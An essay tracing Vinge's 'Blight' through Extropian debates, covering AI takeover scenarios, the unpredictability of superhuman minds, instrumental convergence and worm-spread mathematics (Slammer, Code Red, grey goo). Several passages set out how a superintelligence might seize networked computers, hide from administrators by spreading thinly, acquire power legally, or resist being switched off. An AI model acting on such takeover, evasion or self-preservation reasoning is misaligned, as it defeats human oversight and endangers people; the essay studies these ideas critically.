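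The historian Janet Abbate credits the novella with inspiring a generation of computer scientists to think about life online in new ways. Clemmensen (1997) described its plot as the awakening of the Web, although Vinge wrote it before the Web existed. He compared the internet to very pure water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a slight disturbance turns it to ice. He thought the hardware for a superhuman mind already existed or soon would, and that somebody only had to write the right software.

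Clemmensen had described the process in an April 1996 essay that he later lost, but Damien Broderick (2002) had kept a copy and reposted it in *Paths to the Singularity*. Clemmensen expected the first such entity to be only modestly better than the cleverest human at technical invention. It would rewrite its own software and, within a few hours, make the best use of every computer it could reach, probably the whole internet. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order machine tools and more computers from them. A human-level intelligence would need a few days to three weeks for this stage, but the entity might need only hours. After that, he thought, humans would be unable to comprehend its growth.

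Clemmensen gave no calculation for these times, and three weeks is very little time for factories that must obtain materials and build new equipment. His account of the first entity is closer to *True Names*. He expected it to be a partnership between a computer and one or more people, in which the people set goals and recognise patterns while the machine stores, retrieves and calculates. A joystick, a microphone and a good moving display might be enough to connect them.

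This resembles the Blight's rise at the High Lab, but Clemmensen wanted it to happen soon. He argued that delay would be futile if the superintelligence was going to be bad, and that if it was going to be good, people it could have saved would die in the meantime. He dismissed attempts to design a good one because he thought either a rival would finish first or the design would make no difference. But he also worried that racist or fascist collaborators might make the early entity do "something weird" until it outgrew their ideas. If its makers can influence it even for a while, their choices during that time might matter a great deal, which weakens his case for hurrying.

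### Could a clever enough program break into everything?

Sandberg was not sure that Clemmensen's scenario was a perversion attack. He took Vinge's term to mean a sneaky takeover of vital systems to use them against somebody, and Clemmensen's program might not be aimed at anyone. When Clemmensen questioned the distinction, Sandberg decided that a perversion attack was hostile, or at least carried out without the consent of those affected, so the heroes of *True Names* had committed one even though their reasons were good.

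They also disagreed about whether the takeover was possible. Sandberg called it a myth that a sufficiently smart being could crack everything, and said that even a superintelligence would need time to break into computers. Clemmensen replied that the program could start with almost undefended machines, use them to become more intelligent, then move on to slightly better defended ones. Many owners left their machines open because they expected a break-in to cost less than protection. He asked his readers when they had last changed their passwords, and whether those passwords combined a spouse's initials with digits from their telephone number.

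Sandberg answered that a hidden program could use only a little of each machine, since heavy use would attract attention. It would therefore have to run as many small pieces, with delays between them, and one system administrator who noticed could warn the others. If the program were on 5,000 machines, and each independently had one chance in a thousand of exposing it, the chance that nobody noticed would be 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7%. Sandberg's objection is strong against a program that must stay hidden for long, but weaker if the program can grow faster than administrators can respond. Clemmensen's argument depended on each group of captured machines adding enough intelligence to capture the next, and neither man had evidence about whether this would happen.

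Alexander Chislenko (1996) thought the program might not need to break in. He suggested that it could offer better search engines and other software, broker transactions in online markets, and legally acquire much of the world's power. By the time people were too weak to resist, it would own practically everything. He called this a "friendly perversion" and thought something like it was already under way, since most people, including those in power, were unaware of the most important processes shaping civilisation. People would consent to the takeover, so it would not meet Sandberg's definition, and an administrator watching for intruders would not find any.

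The last of these contributions came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky (1996) drew on his experience with MOOs, text-based virtual worlds whose users can program objects and places. In a game on one of them, LambdaMOO, he found that a room's code could change the amount of magic present, and that the software didn't check who had written that code. Any player could therefore program a room and cast enormously powerful spells in it. More often, he wrote, an intruder linked several small flaws into a fatal chain. He expected future computers to contain huge amounts of slightly flawed code too, and concluded that a superintelligence would get through their security "without even trying".

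His example supports the narrower claim that a skilled person can find flaws the designers missed. It does not show how hard it would be to find flaws in better-defended systems, or whether defenders with equally good tools would find them first. Yudkowsky himself had worked on the defenders' side in the MOOs, trying to build systems that nobody could crack.

### What Yudkowsky took from Vinge

During a debate in which Vinge took part, Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list how he had come across Vinge. The economist Robin Hanson organised the debate, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, in 1998. He invited 34 people to comment, and thirteen did. Vinge replied, and the discussion then moved to the list for two weeks in September. Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that a few more years of technical progress could plausibly produce superhuman intelligence, and that such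 intelligence would lead to kinds of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past progress.

On the second day of the open discussion, Yudkowsky posted *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (1998), in which he recalled borrowing Vinge's collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987) from a library. On page 47 he read Vinge's description of the Singularity, after which the world would pass "beyond our understanding". Yudkowsky thought first that Vinge was right, and then that he knew how he would spend the rest of his life. A few months later he published the essay *Staring into the Singularity*, but by 1998 he thought large parts of it were wrong.

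Yudkowsky's account draws directly on Vinge's idea of the Singularity but does not mention the Blight, although his word for future superintelligences, "Powers", comes from *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He had at first been sure that the Powers would be ethical and that he would therefore survive and become one. In the 1998 message he still expected them to be ethical, but no longer thought this would stop them from taking people apart for "spare atoms" if efficiency required it. He accepted that superintelligence might kill everyone, but he still wanted the Singularity to happen and had not yet concluded that people should try to prevent or delay it.

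Two years earlier, in a thread on "the SI that ate Chicago" (SI stands for superintelligence), Clemmensen (1996) had similarly written that such a mind might destroy humanity as a trivial side effect of something else it was doing. Clemmensen (1998) later called a superintelligence's motives "intrinsically unpredictable", so people had no reason to expect it to be hostile, kind or indifferent. Vinge's Blight seems less indifferent, since it looks forward to ruling again. The Extropians used Vinge's vocabulary but considered a wider range of dangers than the one in his novel.

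### From a character's name to a common noun

Newcomers sometimes found this vocabulary confusing. In the 1997 exchange that Clemmensen answered, a list member said he had read Vinge's essay and remembered nothing in it about the Web becoming intelligent or about "Powers", which he took to be pure science fiction. The Extropians had combined terms from Vinge's novels with the argument of his essay, and they did not always say which source they were using.

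Eugene Leitl (1998) used "Blight" for a type of event in *Re: Singularity or Holocaust*, a February 1998 reply to someone who doubted that anybody could prepare for the Singularity. Leitl thought that would depend on the kind of Singularity. People might get through a slow and benign one, but they would have no chance at all in "a full-blown DIY Blight", which he described as the sudden appearance of one or more "malignant/indifferent Powers". These Powers might come from the Web becoming superintelligent or from an out-of-control experiment in artificial life, software that evolves as living things do.

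Leitl kept Vinge's capital letter, but his use of "a" and "DIY" shows that he meant something people might build on Earth, and that there could be more than one. He also included indifferent Powers, so a Blight in his sense did not have to be malicious. He evidently expected his readers to know the idea already, since he said he was only rehashing the list's frequently asked questions.

Sandberg gave the word a stricter meaning in *Transhuman Terminology*, his online glossary of the movement's language. In the version that survives in *Lexicon of Terms*, a blight is "a malign infomorph that uses perversion attacks to increase its own power". The entry likens it to a computer virus, "but with intelligence", and cites Vinge's 1992 novel as the first use. "Infomorph" also came from fiction; Charles Platt coined it in his 1991 novel *The Silicon Man*.

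Each part of this definition excludes something. The warlocks in *True Names* use perversion attacks to increase their power, but they are not malign. An ordinary virus may spread widely but has no intelligence. The glossary has a separate term, "berserker", for a self-reproducing machine whose makers programmed it to destroy life, whereas a blight is more interested in using its victims than in killing them.

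Sandberg's definition keeps the Blight's method of spreading but leaves out much of what happens in the novel. It does not require an ancient archive or people who build the threat by following the archive's recipes. It also does not require a blight to be incomprehensible, and calling a blight malign assumes that somebody understands at least roughly what it aims to do.

### Blights and perversities in Orion's Arm

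The idea that a blight may be impossible to understand returned in Orion's Arm, a science-fiction setting that volunteers have been building online since 2000. Sandberg wrote many of its entries, and its contributors credit his glossary for some of their terms. M. Alan Kazlev and Steve Bowers (2001), in *Blight*, define a blight as a malign "transapient", a mind beyond the human level, that tries to seize control of others to increase its own power. This is close to Sandberg's wording, but they add that a blight turns its victims into beings like itself and that its objectives and behaviour "may be completely incomprehensible". Kazlev first published the entry in October 2001 and Bowers added to it later, so the quoted line may not date from 2001.

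Kazlev and Bowers also let a blight take many more forms. It can be an infomorph, a swarm of self-copying machines, a fleet, or a whole culture with a destructive belief system. One of their examples is the Geminga Orthodoxy, whose superhuman leader worshipped a pulsar. Burkhead had argued in 1996 that a perversion attack could work through belief, and a blight in Orion's Arm can too.

Contributors to the setting distinguish blights from perversities, but not all in the same way. The setting has an entry on blights, an overview in Orion's Arm's *Perversities and Blights*, and a separate definition in Stephen Inniss's *Perversity* (2005).

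| Source | Blight | Perversity |
|---|---|---|
| Kazlev and Bowers | Takes over others and makes them like itself | Seeks only to damage and destroy |
| Orion's Arm overview | Expands openly, often overwhelming victims with self-copying machines; a few mainly destroy | Infiltrates systems that still seem to work normally, in order to assimilate them |
| Inniss | Spreads and assimilates others | Any malignant entity that ordinary people would consider insane; it may also be a blight |

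The overview and the entry on blights contradict each other about assimilation. The contributors also disagree about Verifex, a superhuman mind that caused a star cluster to explode. Inniss lists it as a perversity, but the overview says most authorities in the setting do not, because Verifex never tried to increase its power. The overview also says that the categories are fuzzy, and that a blight would regard an ordinary empire as a blight. Vinge's Blight would be both a perversity and a blight by the overview's definitions, because it infiltrates the High Lab while everything there seems normal and later conquers openly with fleets.

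### How far the word spread

The noun "blight" was never common. Its traceable uses come from a few connected places: Leitl's message, Sandberg's glossary and its copies, and Orion's Arm. Even on the Extropians' list, the members who spent two weeks discussing the Blight's methods wrote about "perversion attacks" and "the SI". Sullivan used "the Blight" only for Vinge's character. Unlike "singularity", which had an essay and a public debate to support it, "blight" remained a term for readers who knew the novel or played with the setting it had influenced.

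None of these writers uses "blight" for technology that spreads, that nobody can understand, and that has no hostile or superhuman mind behind it. Chislenko came close in 1996. He wrote that people no longer understood the processes shaping their civilisation, but he called the result a "friendly perversion" and expected it to become intelligent. Leitl's Powers are indifferent rather than hostile, but they are still superintelligences.

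The nearest case in fiction is in Orion's Arm's *Transcendence Blights and Perversities*. Somebody mistakenly raises a swarm of construction machines to superhuman intelligence, and it starts turning moons into computing material, killing many of the people who live there. It does not seem to use the material for anything or to be hostile to its victims, and nobody can see what it wants. But the swarm is still a superhuman mind, so calling a technology a blight merely because it spreads and people cannot understand it extends the word beyond its transhumanist meaning.

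## Why might a more intelligent system be impossible to understand?

People who call a mind incomprehensible may mean that nobody can predict its next move, that nobody can find out what it wants, or that no human could follow its reasons even if it explained them. Writers of fiction often mean that no human author could portray it.

A mind can be hard to understand in one way but not in others. Spectators cannot predict a chess champion's moves, but they know he wants to win. A blackmailer may hide her aim, although anyone would understand it if she stated it. A mathematician's proof may baffle almost every reader, even when they all know what he was trying to do. A novelist may fail to portray a saint whose neighbours found her easy to understand. The Blight is reputed to be incomprehensible in all these ways, but it deserves that reputation more in some than in others.

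### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky asks what he can mean by calling Garry Kasparov a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky plays too badly to tell the two apart by their moves. To predict either player's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his prediction of the result. He expects the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

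In his other example, a local friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at each junction, but he is confident that they will arrive. To predict this, he needs to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city, but he doesn't need to know where the drive starts.

Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI safety, has an entry on *Vingean uncertainty*, which is named after Vinge. The term means being unable to predict a smarter agent's moves but able to predict what those moves will achieve. The entry's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a match in 1997.

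If you could always predict the chess computer Deep Blue's next move, you could play against Kasparov at least as well as it did by making the moves you predicted. So if you are a worse player than Deep Blue, there must be positions in which you can't predict its move. Its programmers were worse players, so they could not always foresee its moves, although they still knew it would choose moves aimed at winning.

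The argument still leaves room for prediction. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* applies it only to people without a machine's help. Anyone with a copy of Deep Blue can run it to find the next move, without understanding chess any better. Even without a copy, people can predict some moves. If Deep Blue can win a queen for nothing, a beginner can guess what it will do. People already know the best play in noughts and crosses, so even a superintelligence could not surprise them by playing better. Running a copy is no help with the Blight, because doing so would wake it.

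Arbital's entry also uses a thought experiment to explain why a forecast of the result is more than a collection of guesses about moves. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you write down a probability for every legal move. If you know nothing about chess and there are twenty legal moves, you can give each 5%. A second player, RandomBlue, chooses its moves at random according to your probabilities. You assign the same probabilities to both players' moves at every turn, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and to do much better against RandomBlue.

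The difference is clearest when one of them makes a move you thought unlikely. Write *EU*[*x*] for the chance of winning that Deep Blue calculates for a move *x*. Leaving ties aside, it plays *x* only if

*EU*[*x*] > *EU*[*y*] for every other legal move *y*.

If the more intelligent program plays an unexpected move *z*, it has calculated that *z* is better than every other move, including the one you thought best. You have probably missed something, and you should lower your expectations for the rest of the game. If RandomBlue plays *z*, it has randomly picked a move that you rated poorly, probably with good reason, and your prospects improve. With unlimited computing power, you could trace every possible game from your probabilities, and the puzzle would disappear.

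How reliably the smarter side wins depends on the game. Skill matters so much in chess that one engine, LeelaPieceOdds, can beat people after starting a piece or more down. Its opponents feel they should be winning but can't work out how to use their advantage. Skill helps much less in pinball. Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, calculated that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk. Twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 240 million, which turns an error the size of an atom into one the size of the disks. No intelligence could plan much further ahead without measuring the ball's position more finely than an atom's width. Where wars or markets behave like this, a superintelligence would have less of an advantage than it has at chess.

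How well a system can be predicted also depends on which actions are open to it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, points out that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but can be sure that it won't reach out and knock over the board. The people at the High Lab rely on a similar limit when they trust the inert archive, and so do the frigate's crew when they shut down their sensors. A forecast that the Blight would stop the frigate "somehow" would have been correct, but the crew would not have known from it to look for a backdoor.

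### The case for a deeper kind of opacity

Vinge thought the gap would be much wider than the one between a novice and a grandmaster. In a message included in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), a selection from the Extropians' discussion of his ideas, he compared it to the difference between a chimpanzee and a human or, jokingly, a goldfish and a human. People had coped with earlier technological change because their minds were flexible enough to catch up, but he expected this change to exceed that flexibility. He also compared this change to a four-cell embryo growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but he thought the change was too great for that description to fit.

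Brad Templeton, who published the hypertext edition of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, used the origin of language as his example in *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004). Proto-humans without language could not have understood the beauty of poetry, however long somebody spent explaining it, because any explanation would have had to use language.

If there is another step above language as large as the step up to language, a superintelligence might have reasons that no human could grasp. Comparing humans with animals cannot show whether such a step exists. The comparison also gives little support to the claim that people could not predict such a mind at all. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, noted that insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked whether their built-in model of the world works on humans. A butterfly avoids people as it avoids any large animal, which is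 often the right thing to do, and lice, fleas and cockroaches have prospered alongside people. Finney concluded that humans might likewise predict simple things about superhuman minds without understanding their thoughts. Such predictions could still miss serious dangers, just as a cockroach's model of humans does not include insecticide.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has tried to replace such analogies with proofs. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), he claims to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He supposes that a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could then make the same decisions and would be equally smart. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition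 must be false. He repeats the proof in *On Controllability of AI* (2020).

This argument extends the Deep Blue argument beyond chess and has the same limits. It shows only that no unaided person could predict every decision a superintelligence makes. People might still predict some of them, and Yampolskiy allows that they might do better than random guessing. The proof also has no bearing on whether people could discover a superintelligence's goals, because it is meant to hold even when they know them.

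Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI systems could not accurately explain some of their decisions, and that people would not understand some of the explanations the systems could give. This might happen if a complete account of a decision was too long for anyone to follow, and any account short enough to follow left out something that affected the decision. Large companies already make decisions that no single employee could fully explain, and people tolerate this. It would be far worse if the dangerous decisions were the ones nobody could explain, but an argument that some decisions cannot be explained does not establish which ones.

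*Chess and Antirealism*, a philosophy paper, draws a more sweeping conclusion from chess. It argues that because the best programs beat the best human players, there is good reason to think those players don't understand how to make winning moves. It then infers that the best human theories about unobservable things are probably wrong too. The first step is doubtful. Mr. G would lose to Kasparov, which is evidence that his understanding is incomplete, but he still understands a great deal about winning moves and uses that knowledge to beat nearly everyone else.

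People might not even be able to state what a posthuman mind wants. In *The Disconnection Thesis*, the philosopher David Roden (2013) imagines descendants of humanity who share a rich form of thinking that does not use language. They might lose beliefs and desires of the kind that a sentence can express, such as the belief that snow is white, so asking what their goal is might make no sense. Roden also takes up Vinge's suggestion that closely linked minds might have no lasting self, in which case they might have no sense of a life that could go well or badly for them.

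Roden leaves open the possibility that people could understand posthumans. He defines posthumans as products of human technology that have gone "feral", meaning that they can function and reproduce outside the system of people, machines and institutions that produced them. He thinks nobody could infer their important characteristics from the starting conditions, so people would have to let the process run and then study the result. People would be permanently unable to understand posthumans only if that inability were part of a fixed human essence, and Roden does not believe in essences.

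Roden's argument against an unbridgeable gap works only against the very strong claim that the limit on human understanding is essential. If ordinary brains cannot hold enough at once, people who have to deal with posthumans will be just as lost if the limit is accidental. Roden accepts that posthuman thought might be incomprehensible to anyone without similar alterations, and suggests that beings who could think in both ways might act as interpreters. He also notes that *A Fire Upon the Deep* has "applied theologians", who study the Powers from observatories. Pham Nuwen, a man with part of a Power in his head, comes close to being the kind of interpreter Roden has in mind.

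The claim about authors came from a rejected story. After "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with artificially increased intelligence, Vinge wanted to write a sequel about the first human to receive the same treatment. The magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected his attempt, telling him, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." The chess argument explains part of the difficulty, because an author who wants to show a character's brilliant idea has to think of it first. But unlike chess players, authors can spend a month on something a character says in a second, and they decide which plans succeed.

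A failure to imagine the story would not prove much about the world. In a message to the list, Damien Sullivan imagined people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities". He wrote that this would defeat a science-fiction writer, even if an economist watching it noticed only a modest rise in national output.

### Replies from the symposium

In Hanson's 1998 symposium, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, more participants attacked unknowability than any other part of Vinge's position. Hanson thought Vinge had treated intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand those much higher up. In his view, goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, an ability humans gained when they acquired a general language. Once a mind has that ability, how well it understands another depends mainly on how much it knows about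 minds in general, and Hanson thought humans already had the concepts to understand many minds more capable than their own. When a subject is too complex for one person, a group can often understand it.

Sullivan made a similar argument from computing. A person with enough time and paper can carry out any procedure a computer can, so he saw no reason to think a Power could have kinds of thoughts that people could not follow. The difference between a human and a Power might be like the difference between a computer with 4 kilobytes of memory and one with 16 megabytes, while a difference in kind would be like that between a computer and a wristwatch. He thought a liberal-minded person could understand anything a Power did, "given time and data", though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

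The difficulty may be how long an explanation takes to read. A reader who checks one step every second for eight hours a day would need about 35 days to read an explanation with a million steps, and about 95 years to read one with a billion. A thousand readers could divide the billion steps between them and finish in 35 days, as Hanson's point about groups suggests, but none of them would have followed the whole explanation. Hanson and Sullivan make a good case that humans are the right sort of creature to understand a superintelligence, but they do not show that any human would understand it in time to act.

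Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but he said he had found a more level-headed view increasingly plausible over the previous five or ten years. He imagined a creature much like a human but with extraordinarily good intuition. It would unconsciously combine enormous amounts of information, while the part that made the decisions might be no deeper than a person. Such a creature would be easy to talk to, but it might be unable to explain its best decisions, as people are often unable to explain a hunch.

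Other participants concentrated on prediction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to the strong form of Vinge's claim, that people cannot know anything about the world after the Singularity. Anyone who believed this would have no reason to work towards a good outcome, because they could not know what their actions would do. Bostrom thought people could learn a good deal by asking what values the makers of the first superintelligence held, since it would have the power to make the world fit the values they gave it. He acknowledged that the makers might give it the wrong values by mistake. His method would not work at the High Lab, where the researchers supply the machinery and the Blight already has its own aims.

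For the physicist Michael Nielsen, prediction only requires people to consider some futures more probable than others. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but an informed person could think it very likely. Nielsen also thought that physics and computer science could rule some futures out. In 1982, physicists used principles known since the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, and a superintelligence would face this limit too. Vinge's Zones are a fictional limit of this kind. Nielsen was less sure that anyone could say much about a superintelligence's politics or economics.

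At the symposium, Yudkowsky argued that people's default assumptions rested on evolution, everyday physics and game theory, and that none of these would still work as a guide. He retreated considerably from that position in his later examples of Kasparov and the drive to the airport. Hanson's practical objection to such views was that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block that stopped clever people from thinking past a certain point. He quoted Sandberg's remark that it ended inquiry as an appeal to the will of God does.

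By the time the open discussion began, Vinge was defending his milder claim, that later progress would merely be harder to understand. Hanson found this hard to object to and was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable". The milder claim also fits Vinge's fiction better, since he could hardly have set a plot among the Powers if nobody could say anything about them.

### Foreseeing the means without knowing the ends

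Yudkowsky's forecasts about Kasparov and his friend work because he knows what they want. Nobody knows what the Blight wants, but a different argument might still make some of its conduct predictable. Bostrom gave an early version of this argument at the symposium when he predicted that a superintelligence would begin to colonise space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He did not derive this from any particular goal. He thought a superintelligence's only goal might even be to turn the matter of the universe into park benches, although he could not see why anyone would build such a system.

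The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro developed the idea in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), starting from the economic theory of rational choice. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it continues to exist, keeps the same goal, improves its abilities and has more resources. Omohundro therefore expected sufficiently advanced systems to pursue these things unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Even a robot built only to play chess might resist being switched off, break into other machines and copy itself, because it can't win games while it is off. The novice who trusts a chess program not to upset the board is relying on the program being too limited to find such strategies.

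In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom used the term instrumental convergence for the general thesis that agents with very different final goals would seek similar means, such as resources and their own survival. He also claimed that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. If both claims are right, an observer who knows that a mind is intelligent can predict quite a lot about what it will try to get first, but almost nothing about its final goal.

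Arbital uses a giant alien machine to illustrate how people could be more certain of its builders' methods than of their purposes. Those who found it might recognise metal pipes as a good way to keep a shape, and superconducting cables as a good way to carry power, without any idea what the power was for.

The thesis concerns what would be useful to a mind, which may not do all of it. The argument applies to an agent that plans far ahead towards a fairly stable goal, so it may not cover Roden's posthumans, whose thinking might not contain goals of that kind. An agent with a small goal is also a less obvious danger. A mind that wants to build one park bench by Tuesday has little use for a galaxy's resources, although it might still resist anybody who tried to switch it off before it finished.

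Nielsen's contribution to the symposium suggests a further objection, that a superintelligence might want resources that people do not use. He observed that Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that humans and bacteria can both claim to dominate the Earth because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Vinge liked the comparison and suggested that superintelligences might prefer the surface of a neutron star, where data could move faster, but he worried that second- and third-rate superhumans might still be stuck where people live. He also thought people might fail to recognise a superintelligence as a mind and take it for a force of nature, and he gave the Zones in his novel as an example.

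Even an agent that wants what people have need not take it by force. Max More expected a superintelligence to need money and other people's cooperation, and so to work largely at the pace of the existing economy. Someone watching for conquest might then see only a successful business. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom warned that instrumental convergence does not make an agent's behaviour easy to predict, because the agent might pursue familiar means in ways nobody has thought of. Vingean uncertainty about moves therefore applies to these means as well, and people might be able to predict that a mind will try to protect itself without having any idea how it will do so.

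Convergence has an awkward consequence for anyone trying to work out a mind's final goal from its behaviour. Suppose *A* and *B* are two goals it might have, and *E* is everything an observer has seen it do. By the rules of probability,

*P*(*A* | *E*) / *P*(*B* | *E*) = [*P*(*E* | *A*) / *P*(*E* | *B*)] × [*P*(*A*) / *P*(*B*)].

The left side compares the two goals after the observation, and the last fraction compares them before it. If both goals would have led to the same behaviour, the fraction in square brackets after the equals sign is 1, and the observer has learned nothing about which goal the mind has. Convergence that makes a mind's behaviour easier to predict therefore also makes its goal harder to infer from that behaviour.

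### How much of the Blight can anyone read?

Even another Power, Old One, fails to predict the Blight's moves. Old One realises that the attack on Relay is a diversion only when the attack is already killing it. The Blight's wider conduct is much easier to understand. It takes over more and more computers and minds, and it destroys what could destroy it. It is also searching for something, as Sandor could already tell while watching only from outside. Its fear of Countermeasure is the easiest part of its behaviour to explain, because it can hardly get whatever else it wants while Countermeasure exists.

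The Blight's conquests are harder to explain by instrumental convergence alone. The other Powers presumably have goals too and could use resources, yet most of them leave the Beyond in peace, perhaps because the Transcend has more to offer them. An observer who knew only about instrumental convergence might have expected every Power to behave like the Blight, and would have been wrong nearly every time. This difference suggests that the Blight wants dominion more for its own sake than as a step towards something else, which fits its mood in the prologue.

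The characters may therefore know more about the Blight's goals than they think. They keep asking why it wants dominion, and they assume that the answer is beyond them. But a Power, like a person, must want some things for their own sake. If dominion is one of those things for the Blight, there is no further reason for a greater mind to understand.

The Blight never explains its reasoning honestly, so the novel leaves open whether humans could follow such an explanation. Its victims can follow what it tells them, but they misunderstand the Blight because it deceives them, and a much less intelligent enemy could do the same.

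## What does intelligence add to a threat that copies itself?

A threat does not need a mind to spread faster than people can respond. It only needs each copy to help make more copies without further human action. Computer worms, programs that spread across a network by exploiting security flaws, have done this for decades. The equations that describe their spread also help show what the Blight gains from intelligence.

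### How a mindless copier grows

Suppose that *I* computers are infected at time *t*, and that each of them infects *K* others per second. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *K* · *I*, which gives *I*(*t*) = *I*₀ · e^(*Kt*).

Here *I*₀ is the number infected at the start and e is about 2.718. The number infected doubles every 0.693/*K* seconds, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This exponential growth has to stop eventually because the worm runs out of victims.

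Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, allowed for this in a model of a worm that tries internet addresses at random. Let *N* be the number of vulnerable computers and *a* the share of them already infected. As *a* rises, more attempts hit computers that already have the worm, and only a share 1 − *a* of the otherwise successful attempts finds a new victim:

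d*a*/d*t* = *K* · *a* · (1 − *a*), which gives *a*(*t*) = e^(*K*(*t* − *T*)) / (1 + e^(*K*(*t* − *T*))).

*T* is the moment when half the vulnerable computers are infected. This is the logistic equation, whose curve is almost exponential at first and then levels off as *a* approaches 1.

For a worm of this kind, *K* depends on how fast each copy searches and how common vulnerable computers are. If each infected computer tries *s* addresses per second and the internet has *A* addresses, *K* = *s* · *N*/*A*.

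### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Microsoft had released a fix about six months earlier. The worm was 376 bytes long, about as much text as sixty English words, and fitted into a single packet of data. An infected computer could therefore send out copies continuously without waiting for replies.

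Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that each infected computer made about 4,000 infection attempts per second in the early phase. They counted about 75,000 infected addresses. With 4.3 billion addresses on the internet, the formula for *K* gives 0.07 new victims per second per infected computer, or a doubling time of about ten seconds. They measured a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, give or take one. The formula predicts slightly slower growth than they measured, perhaps because the count of 75,000 is a minimum and missed some victims.

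Going from one infected computer to 75,000 would take 16.2 doublings, or 138 seconds at 8.5 seconds each. Moore and colleagues reported that the worm had infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes.

The shortage of computers left to infect explains little of this gap. With the same doubling time, the logistic equation reaches 90% after about 165 seconds, roughly half a minute later than pure doubling. Congestion mattered more. The worm's traffic peaked after about three minutes, at some 55 million attempts per second across the internet. At the early average rate, 75,000 computers would have made 300 million per second. The copies were competing for the network's capacity, and some networks had shut down under the load.

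Nobody knows exactly how large the gap was. Ten minutes is an upper limit, and most of the infections happened in the first few minutes. A mistake in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever trying the addresses that researchers were monitoring, so the researchers could not count infections minute by minute. The uncertainty about *N* hardly matters by comparison, because doubling the number of victims would have added only 8.5 seconds at the same doubling time.

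Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines. Many sites were blocking it within an hour. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), the journal version of the study, notes that the blocking relieved the congestion but did nothing to limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer already had the worm.

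### When an outbreak dies out

Neither equation lets anybody clean an infected computer. To add this, let *r* be the share of infected computers that people clean each second, and let *v* be the share of the original *N* that the worm can still infect. Then

d*I*/d*t* = *K* · *v* · *I* − *r* · *I* = (*K* · *v* − *r*) · *I*.

The number of infected computers falls whenever *K* · *v* is smaller than *r*, or in other words whenever

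*R* = *K* · *v*/*r* < 1.

An infected computer stays infected for 1/*r* seconds on average, so *R* is the average number of others it infects in that time. If *R* is below 1, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out, even if many vulnerable computers remain.

For Slammer, *K* was about 0.082 per second. At the start, when *v* was 1, defenders could have stopped it only by cleaning each infected computer within about 12 seconds on average. If they had taken an hour, *R* would have been about 294, and they could have prevented the outbreak only by patching about 99.7% of the vulnerable computers in advance.

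Cleaning a server does not always protect it from reinfection. A specialist told IT World Canada, a trade publication, that administrators could get rid of Slammer easily by restarting the server, patching it or closing the port the worm used. But a server that has only been restarted can catch the worm again. If every administrator only restarted infected servers after an hour, the infection would never die out and would settle at 1 − *r*/*K* of the vulnerable computers, again about 99.7%.

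Patching helps even when it comes too late to stop the first wave. Staniford and colleagues estimated that the Code Red worm of July 2001 began with a *K* of about 1.8 per hour. When it returned on 1 August, *K* was about 0.7, which is consistent with owners having fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in eleven days. The worm still spread, because at that rate each infected server initially infected another about every 86 minutes, and owners were not cleaning servers that quickly. Moore and colleagues concluded from Slammer that defences against fast worms have to be automatic.

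### Grey goo

The same arithmetic applies to machines that turn matter into copies of themselves. Eric Drexler, whose proposal for confining a superintelligence Vinge rejected, described such machines in *Engines of Creation* (1986). *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) quotes his example of a microscopic machine that builds a copy of itself every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, one machine becomes more than 68 billion. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" of this kind could destroy the biosphere within days, a danger that became known as grey goo.

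In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (2000) estimated that the smallest physically plausible replicator would have about 70 million atoms and need about 100 seconds to copy itself. One such machine and its copies would have to double in number about 109 times to use up all the carbon in living things. If each new part went to work the moment it was finished, this would take about 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

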